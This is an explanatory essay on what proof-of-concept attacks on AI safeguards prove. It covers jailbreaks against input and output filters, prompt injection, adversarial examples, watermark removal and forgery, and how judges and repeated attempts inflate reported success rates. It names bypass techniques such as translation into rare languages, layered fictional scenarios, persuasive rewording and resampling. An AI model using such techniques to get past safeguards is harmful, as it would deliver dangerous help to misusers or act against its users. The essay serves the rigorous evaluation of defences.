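# What can be inferred from proof-of-concept attacks on AI safety mechanisms

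## Safeguards, attacks and three levels of conclusion

A proof-of-concept attack on an AI safety mechanism is a demonstration, usually by researchers, in which a safeguard fails at least once under stated conditions. A safeguard (or defence) is a mechanism that is meant to keep people from misleading an AI system, misusing it, or passing its output off as something else. Even when a demonstration works, it can be hard to tell how much to conclude from it, as a small invented example shows.

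Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter is a small classifier trained on several thousand requests, some harmless and some asking for help with dangerous pathogens, and it blocks any message that scores as dangerous. A researcher rewrites one blocked request, the filter lets the new version through, and the chatbot answers in full. After the researcher publishes this, three readers draw different conclusions from the same message. The first concludes that the filter has a flaw, the second that all filters of this kind have it, including competitors', and the third that nobody can prevent the misuse of chatbots.

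Their conclusions concern different things. The *implementation* is this particular filter, with its training data, settings and bugs. The *class* is every safeguard based on the same idea. The *goal* is what the safeguard is meant to achieve, here keeping dangerous help from people who would misuse it. A flaw in the implementation can be patched, but if the class is flawed, the company needs a different kind of safeguard. If the goal can't be achieved, the company has to live with the misuse or stop offering the chatbot. One bypass is enough to show that this filter can fail, though no number of blocked messages would show that it can't. The bypass alone doesn't show that the whole class is flawed or that the goal can't be achieved.

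Whether an attack shows that the goal has failed depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is that no user ever obtains dangerous help, the one answer the researcher obtained defeated it for that chatbot on that day, but did not show that every future chatbot must fail too. If the goal is to make misuse rare or difficult, a reader needs to know how long the researcher worked and what other obstacles a real attacker would meet. Such obstacles usually exist. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage.

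### One filter, many classes

The class seems to be the natural middle level, but which safeguards belong to it depends on how we sort them. The company's filter is a text classifier trained on labelled examples. It checks messages one at a time before they reach the chatbot, and never sees the answers. Sorting by each of these features would group the filter with a different set of safeguards.

Which other safeguards a bypass casts doubt on depends on why the rewritten request got through. If its wording resembled nothing in the filter's training examples, other filters that learned from examples may share the weakness, including filters that read the chatbot's answers. If the message was harmless alone and dangerous only in light of the earlier conversation, anything that judges messages singly may fail in the same way, even a hand-written list of forbidden words. If the danger showed only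 in the answer, the bypass casts doubt on every filter in front of the model, however it was built, but not on a filter on the output. If the company had simply set the blocking threshold too high, the bypass gives no reason to doubt other safeguards. A report that a bypass occurred is compatible with all of these explanations, so a reader who wants to generalise has to find out what the attack exploited.

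Published classifications confirm that there is no single right answer. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort more than forty jailbreak guardrails, meaning external mechanisms that check what enters or leaves a language model. They use six dimensions: the stage at which the guardrail acts, its technique, how much text it judges at once, whether it alters the input, whether it needs access to the model's internals, and whether it explains its verdicts. Guardrails that match on several dimensions can still work differently. Perplexity Filter and Prompt Guard, for example, both inspect the prompt before it reaches the model, and both are classed as "model-based". But Perplexity Filter measures how improbable a text is and blocks gibberish, whereas Prompt Guard is a classifier trained to tell safe inputs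 from unsafe ones. A fluently written attack therefore gets past Perplexity Filter, but its success doesn't show whether Prompt Guard would catch it.

Other papers classify defences differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides jailbreak defences into screening of prompts, changes to the model itself, and guardrails around the whole system. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, uses four dimensions, including the capability to replan, which has no counterpart in the scheme of Wang and colleagues. These schemes help people organise and compare defences, but their categories are unlikely to show which defences fail together.

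### What each safeguard protects and what counts as breaking it

The cases below cover three kinds of safeguard, and "broken" means something different for each: classifiers hardened against adversarial examples, watermarks, and the training and filters that protect language models.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model classifies it wrongly. A hardened classifier protects the correctness of the label: a picture of a stop sign should still come out as a stop sign after an attacker has adjusted the pixels. Researchers make "slightly" exact. Let x be the original input, y its true label, x′ the altered input, f the classifier and D a measure of distance. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give, x′ is a valid adversarial example if

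D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε is some small number. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255. The limit stands in for an assumption, namely that so small a change cannot alter what the picture shows. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the limit. Anyone who holds the classifier and the two images can check a claimed break in seconds.

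The limit suits images but does not apply everywhere. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker trying to get malware past a detector may rewrite as much of the program as they like, so long as it still does its damage. In that case, the defender may care about only one kind of error, labeling a malicious program benign.

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a model's output that lets people tell machine-made text or images from human work. In one widely studied scheme for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model slightly favours green words as it writes. A detector with the key then checks whether green words appear more often than they would by chance. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking, distinguishes two main ways to break such a scheme. In *removal*, the attacker alters marked content until the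 detector misses the mark. In *forgery*, the attacker makes the detector find the mark in content that the scheme never produced.

Both require the attacker to preserve quality, since anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the text. For the same reason, a watermark is robust only relative to a stated kind of change, such as paraphrasing, cropping or compression. No useful watermark survives every change, because an attacker could replace the text with an unrelated one, and a detector that still flagged it would flag practically any text. A detector that tolerates small edits will also flag model output that an attacker has edited slightly to make it offensive. This tolerance helps when the purpose is to spot machine-made text, but it is a weakness when the purpose is to prove who produced it. Zhao and colleagues suggest separate algorithms for the two purposes.

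Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks on language models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes it act against its user's intent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intent the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, usually to obtain content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user, and the damage is leaked private data, deleted files or emails the user never meant to send. Developers defend against both with training, which for jailbreaks means teaching the model to refuse, and with filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

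*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) describes what a jailbreak must get past when a developer uses all of these safeguards together. The system is Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt: a filter reads the prompt, the model answers, and a filter reads the answer. An attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) finds that the answer achieves the attacker's aim. If the chatbot in the invented case had refused the rewritten request, the researcher would have got past the filter without jailbreaking the system. Wang and colleagues therefore record the share of attempts that get past the guardrail separately from the share that achieve their aim, which is the attack success rate.

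Unlike attacks on image classifiers, attacks on language models need a judge. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the harmfulness of an answer is partly a matter of opinion, whereas a wrong label is a plain fact. They add that researchers almost never set any limit like ε on what a jailbreaker may type. In a trivial case they describe, a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which produces a harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

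### Threat models and access

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no restrictions could flip bits in the classifier's memory.

An attack from outside the threat model therefore does not break the defence. Suppose a developer claims robustness against changes whose total size, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is at most 1.5. An attacker follows a different limit, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and succeeds with changes whose total size exceeds 1.5. The attack reveals something useful about the system, but the developer never claimed to stop it. The claim made for the implementation still stands, though the attack may well count against the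 goal, since a real attacker has no reason to respect the developer's choice of limit.

Threat models for jailbreaks vary just as much. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the chat interface, submits one prompt and gets one response, which excludes attackers who adapt over several turns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness to jailbreaks, includes attackers who revise their prompts after seeing refusals and attackers who have access to the model's parameters, but it excludes retraining the model or writing the opening words of its answer. The same model could do well under the narrower assumptions and badly under the wider ones without the results contradicting each other.

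The attacker's budget is also part of the threat model. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. That is reasonable for their question, but a successful attack under their rules does not establish how much an attack would cost, which is most of what matters for a safeguard meant to make misuse expensive.

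Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, sometimes with the model's probability scores. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add *grey-box* attacks for the cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. For watermarks, access depends on whether the attacker can generate more marked text, whether they can query the detector, and whether it returns a score or only a yes or no.

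The attacker's access determines what can be inferred from a result. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse is not true. If an attack gets past the filter using only a chat window, someone who also holds the filter's parameters can get past it too. An attack that needs those parameters, however, may be out of reach for a member of the public. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and justify them as a test against the worst case.

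### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and Kerckhoffs's principle

A static attack comes from earlier work, and the tester applies it without adjusting it to the defence. The company in the invented case would be running a static test if it put a thousand published jailbreak prompts through its filter and counted how many the filter blocked. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, by someone who knows how the defence works. An adaptive attacker would start from the fact that the filter judges one message at a time.

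People developed existing attacks and their usual settings against existing defences, so these attacks may fail against a new defence merely because nobody has retuned them. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard surviving a static attack, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence, as a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to further attacks. By the same reasoning, failing under a static attack is a bad sign, because the defence has not met that minimum.

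An adaptive attack doesn't require white-box access, though adaptiveness and white-box access are easy to confuse. An attacker can read a full description of a filter in the company's publications and design an attack around it, yet have only a chat window to try it in. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless classify adaptive attacks as white-box.

Evaluations let the attacker know the design because of a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs laid down for military ciphers in 1883: a system should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands, so that only the key has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning and set two conditions on whatever the defender keeps secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but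 a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret list of forbidden words also fails the second condition, since a patient user can discover it by trying words.

So the company cannot dismiss the researcher's bypass on the grounds that the researcher had read how the filter works. It could fairly object if the researcher had also had the filter's parameters, which the company keeps on its own servers and which its threat model assumes an attacker cannot obtain. The strength of that objection depends on how well the company guards the parameters.

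## How a reported attack can be wrong or mismeasured

The company might instead answer that the bypass didn't really happen, because the chatbot's reply was wrong or too vague to use. How much this helps the company depends on what the researcher claimed. One verified failure is enough to show that the filter can fail, but it is very little evidence that the filter lets through 60% of dangerous requests while a competitor's lets through 40%.

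In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of an attack. It can serve as an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that requires no counting. It can also be used to measure an attack success rate, which people use to rank models, defences or attacks. Their criticism concerns this second use. They argue that many published comparisons use success rates that measure different things, or that don't measure what they appear to measure.

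### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Both figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor wants to know about future patients. The survival rate among all such patients is the *estimand*, the quantity of interest, and the trial's figure is an *estimate* of it. An attack success rate is also an estimate. It comes from perhaps a hundred test requests, and readers take it to show how often the attack would succeed across all requests of that kind.

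To define the estimand, a tester must also specify in the threat model which requests the attacker might make and what counts as success. Comparing two attack success rates requires *conceptual coherence*, which means that it makes sense to compare their estimands. A doctor would learn very little from comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however large the trial. Comparing rates also requires *measurement validity*, which means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. It won't if the test requests are harmless or the judge misreads the answers.

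Some test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods, wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them counted as successes without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the set, they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Answering harmless requests isn't a safety failure, so a high success rate on them doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

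The instructions given to attackers can also affect the measured success rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, varying only the written instructions and keeping the attacking model, attack algorithm and judge the same. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. Two teams could therefore test the same model for the same harm and report different rates because they gave their attackers different instructions.

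### Repeated attempts

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, which varies the settings a model uses to pick its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% figure came from generating 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings) and judging only the most promising one. The figure for the established attack came from generating and judging a single response to each request.

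The difference matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 392 attempts at a request all fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The attack therefore succeeds on about 98% of requests, compared with 1% if only one response per request is judged.

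An attack's success rate on a single attempt doesn't determine its success rate over many attempts, because the single-attempt rate is an average across requests. Suppose that 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The single-attempt rate is 20%, and the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after 49 tries is also 20%. If instead every request succeeds one time in five, the single-attempt rate is again 20%, but after 49 tries practically every request has succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something like this in two old Llama 2 chat models. As they made the sampling more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

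Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much a sophisticated jailbreak adds to simply repeating a request. They sent each of the 160 requests of Chu and colleagues, unchanged, 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 chat model at a highly random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the judges weren't identical, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect them to agree mostly. They also dispute the harmfulness of these requests, so the 83% doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Still, the result suggests that most of a jailbreak's high score may come from trying many times.

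Counting many attempts is legitimate because a real user can resend a message, and a safeguard that fails one time in a hundred will eventually fail for someone patient. The right K depends on the threat model. If the company suspends an account after three blocked messages, an attack with p = 0.01 has about a 3% chance of succeeding per account, and an attacker would need many accounts to reach the 98% figure.

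### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the success rate that a tester should expect to report is

expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

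Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, A and B, on which the attack truly succeeds half the time, so α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet on average it gives a success rate of 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures follow if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on answers from A, but 0.90 and 0.30 on answers from B:

- model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
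- model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader would conclude that B is less safe, even though only the judge's mistakes differ. Quoting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the accuracy is the same for both.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by solving the formula for α, which gives (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For both models this is 0.5. But the tester needs error rates measured for that model and that attack, and the correction becomes less reliable as TPR and FPR get closer. If they are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and the reported rate doesn't depend on α.

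Some automated judges may be little better than chance at identifying harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this for four judges, after comparing their verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers that five attacks drew from four open models. But the sample makes the judges look worse than they are. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

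The study's evidence about false alarms is harder to dismiss. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that humans had confirmed as harmful.

Such an attack can score so well because repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The earlier formula applies, with the judge's error rate in place of p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. Given 50 independent chances per request, this judge will report success on 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

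Judges can also make a defence look better than it is by missing harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 answers with human labels. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. An attack that succeeded every time would appear to succeed about 6% of the time if the worst of these models judged it.

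### Answers that are no use to the attacker

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests, which gives 150 cases per method, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B, uses written criteria to judge whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

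| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the written criteria. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, even though it gives the attacker no new information.

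Nobody has checked the Qwen3-30B judge against human labels in this setting, so the true rate may differ from 2.7%, but the back-translations show that 96% is far too high. Neither judge is consistently stricter. The trained classifier gives translation a much higher success rate than the written criteria do, and gives the fictional scenarios a much lower one. Someone who wanted to promote a particular attack could therefore choose the judge that gives it the higher success rate.

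Changing the number of attempts also changed the ranking. Under the written criteria, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% on Vicuna, and the fictional scenario scored 32%. The researchers then allowed the fictional scenario five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The fictional scenario then scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

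In a last experiment, the researchers sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged. A single attempt at each request had produced no successes under any of the three judges. After 100 attempts at each, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the written criteria. The researchers also read the answers and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Even by that estimate, whether the model refused was a matter of chance for many requests. The models are small, two of them are old, and the researchers did not repeat the whole experiment to measure how much the results vary, so the exact rates shouldn't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

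Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time as an attack on GPT-4, and illustrated this with the beginning of an answer that seemed to contain bomb-making instructions. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the answers to the end, they found them mostly incoherent or empty, with no usable information about explosives.

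Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than people did on average. The study's own written criteria, which Nguyen and colleagues later borrowed, came within about 0.01 of the human average. Using these criteria, Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried were weak and that the literature had exaggerated their effectiveness. The models of the time were still easy to break, though, because an attacker who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best answer would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

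One reason for empty answers is that a jailbreak can make the model worse at the task. Measuring this on dangerous requests is difficult, because judging a bomb design takes expertise and because nobody outside the developer knows how well the model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both problems by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, through instructions or extra training, or reworded sums so that they seemed to be about something sinister. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

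tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of primary-school math problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, a relative loss known as the jailbreak tax, leaving about 8 correct answers in every 100 the model gave. Across the study, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack got past the refusal and how much ability survived, so an attack's success rate doesn't measure how useful the resulting answers are.

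Defenders can't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of capability was no smaller in larger Llama models, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. An empty answer from an old model is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of attack would produce an empty answer today.

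### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

Reports of attacks on image classifiers can be mistaken too, even though it takes no expertise to tell whether a label is wrong. In a 2024 dispute over one defence, the first reported break was invalid, but the defence turned out to be weak anyway.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a classifier that takes in several copies of a picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise added. They observed that an attack that changes the network's final prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions of earlier layers at dog, so their classifier also combines predictions from many layers. The rule for combining them, called CrossMax, keeps any single overconfident layer from deciding the result.

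They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. This was close to the best known result on CIFAR-10 and better than the best on CIFAR-100. The results were surprising because the defence didn't use adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked pictures, while the leading defences relied on it. The researchers measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but didn't adapt it to the new defence.

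That November, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr published an adaptive attack and reported that it brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes trying to reproduce the attack with new code that tracked the size of every change. Fort got inconsistent results and then checked the attackers' own code. The attack ran in rounds, and the code correctly limited the change within each round to 8/255. But each round started from the picture the previous round had altered, not from the original, so the changes added up. They reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and almost 24/255 after three, and could in principle reach 160/255 after twenty.

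Fort therefore estimates that the changes were up to twenty times too large, while the attackers wrote in their correction that they were ten times too large. At either size, anyone could see the changes. The attack met the condition f(x′) ≠ y in the definition of an adversarial example, but not D(x, x′) ≤ ε. The attackers promptly acknowledged the mistake when Fort pointed it out in December.

Changes of that size lay outside the defence's threat model, so the near-zero figure was no longer evidence against its claim. But the bug was not evidence for the claim either. The supporting evidence was still the original test, in which an off-the-shelf attack had failed.

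In the corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), the original team worked with three researchers who had been testing the defence independently. They trained it with its published code, since the larger models in the original paper weren't public. They then ran AutoAttack on it and got starting robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

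They then strengthened the attack step by step, staying within the limit. On CIFAR-10, a long run of a standard gradient attack lowered accuracy to 54%. Next they designed the altered pictures against a copy of the model that took a simple average of its layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax. Those pictures lowered the real defence's accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradients over many draws of the random noise lowered it to 28%, and using more steps and a different measure of the attack's progress lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 14%. AutoAttack had failed because CrossMax and the noise caused gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients no longer pointed reliably towards nearby adversarial examples.

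Before the corrected report appeared, Fort had measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the model and attacks that respected the limit. This is compatible with 14% because the models differ, and both numbers are well below 48%. Any such figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness because it counts the pictures the model still classified correctly under the attacks tried so far, and adding a better attack can only lower it.

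Fort also questions the 8/255 limit. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels, and people tended to agree with the classifier that the house was a road and the sea was a mountain. If a change within the limit can alter what people see, then some labels counted as wrong aren't wrong. That is a fair point about those two pictures, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes made by their own attack resembled the new label and others did not.

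### What makes a break trustworthy

The corrected report also describes a remedy for the bug. One script runs the attack and saves the altered pictures. A separate script, which doesn't depend on how the attack works, loads them and scores them against the original defence and data. If the second script also measures how far each altered picture is from its original, a mistake like the accumulating changes shows up immediately, whatever its cause.

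Failed attacks also need checking, because a defence can look strong when the attack was broken. Zhang and colleagues used a test that retrains the classifier's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A working attack should then find one every time. The attack in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's original evaluation of their defence found one for only 60% of inputs. If they had run this test before publication, they would have known that their robust accuracy figure was unreliable.

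For language models, the closest equivalent is to save every attempt and its complete answer, so that others can apply a different judge or a different K later. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending each unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, to separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of repeated attempts. They also recommend using different judges to guide the attack and to produce the final score, though they acknowledge that their own study doesn't do this for two of its eight attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, because a single flag may well be a false alarm.

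A researcher who claims only that a safeguard can fail needs much less than this. For the company's filter, the researcher would only need to save the rewritten request, confirm that it gets past the filter under the stated conditions, and have someone who knows the subject read the whole answer.

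## What one break proves, and what a run of breaks makes likely

Suppose nobody disputes that the researcher's rewritten request was within the company's threat model, got past its filter, and produced a usable answer. This one bypass refutes the company's claim that no such attack could succeed, and further bypasses add nothing to the refutation.

It is much harder to settle whether every filter of this kind is breakable. That claim covers filters nobody has built yet, so five broken filters don't establish it, and neither do five hundred. It is also hard to refute. If T is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, the claims are:

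- about the company's filter: every attack in T fails against it
- about the class: for every filter in the class, some attack in T succeeds

To refute the claim about the class, somebody would have to find one filter that stops every attack in T. Testing can't show that a filter does this, because T contains far more attacks than anyone can try.

### Attacks from outside the threat model

An attack that isn't in T doesn't disprove the company's claim, but it can make the claim matter less. Cryptographers met this problem in the 1990s, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held a competition for a new encryption standard. *Status Report on the First Round* describes one candidate, the cipher DFC, which came with a proof that, under a certain mathematical model, part of its design protected it against some forms of attack. Other cryptographers then applied attacks from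 outside the model to ciphers of the same type and to reduced versions of DFC. The proof was still correct, but DFC's designers acknowledged that such a cipher has to be secure by ordinary standards even without the component the proof covered.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives a more damaging example. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved that the system keeps data confidential under a stated policy. Spectre appeared four years later. It attacks processors that save time by executing instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. Executing instructions early causes small differences in timing, from which an attacker can work out secret data. The proof didn't cover timing, because nobody had listed it among the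 things that had to be safe. The real system could therefore leak secrets even though the theorem was still true of the model.

Spectre showed that the threat model was too narrow for the goal. It didn't show that any attack inside the threat model works, or that the same design would still fail once its developers had dealt with timing. But developers can defend a design by saying an attack was outside the threat model only if they stated the model's limits before the attack. Otherwise, they could narrow the threat model after each break and never have to admit one.

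### Which part was at fault

A break inside the threat model can still leave people unsure what went wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. A physicist's prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, but also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but Duhem wrote of such an experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis.

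The company's claim also depended on several assumptions, including that the threshold was well chosen and that the classifier recognises dangerous requests in any wording. The bypass shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false.

A break is harder to interpret when a system has several layers of protection. A jailbreak that gets past an input filter, refusal training and an output filter shows that all three failed to stop that attempt. It doesn't show why each one failed, or which one the developer should have been able to rely on.

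When a theory's prediction has failed, scientists have sometimes blamed a background assumption instead of the theory, with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they again kept the theory and postulated a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. A company that blames its training data for a break and keeps the same type of filter could likewise be right or wrong.

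Even when several explanations fit a bypass, some may be better than others. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects to treating whatever is logically possible as reasonable. To test them, the company can change one thing at a time and rerun the bypass, first with a lower threshold, then with new training examples, then with the earlier conversation included.

Research on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, shows why it matters where a flaw is found. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that a randomized testing tool called Csmith had found in various C compilers. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness. *The HACMS program*, an article on using such proofs against software bugs, explains that these bugs were in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. The proof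 depended on both being correct, so the bugs gave no reason to doubt the part of CompCert it covered.

### Why observation can't refute "this whole class is insecure"

The security researcher Cormac Herley argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that observation can show that something is insecure, but never that it is secure.

1. In the sense that matters to users, a safeguard is secure if it will avoid bad outcomes in the future. Let Y be the set of safeguards that will.
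2. Nobody can observe that a safeguard belongs to Y. A failure shows that it doesn't, but years without a failure are compatible with a failure tomorrow. Herley used a password of six lower-case characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the prediction that someone will eventually guess it.
3. Suppose someone claims that a feature X is necessary for security. Refuting this would take a safeguard that lacks X and belongs to Y. Since nobody can observe membership of Y, no observation can refute the claim.
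4. Suppose instead that someone claims that a feature Z is sufficient for insecurity. This means that being without Z is necessary for security, so observation can't refute it either.
5. The claim that X is sufficient for security is different, because one broken safeguard that has X refutes it.

Calling a whole class of defences insecure means that belonging to the class is sufficient for insecurity. A critic who says this about text filters may be right, but watching filters could never show that the critic is wrong. If a filter has held for ten years, the critic can answer that it will be broken eventually. Herley's concern is that defenders keep adding measures and never find grounds to drop one. With classes of defence, researchers may instead abandon a good idea, with nothing to correct them later.

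Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, replies that this is mostly true, but that people can still estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of security measures, though this is often more art than science. Herley agrees and wants people to make such estimates and comparisons more often.

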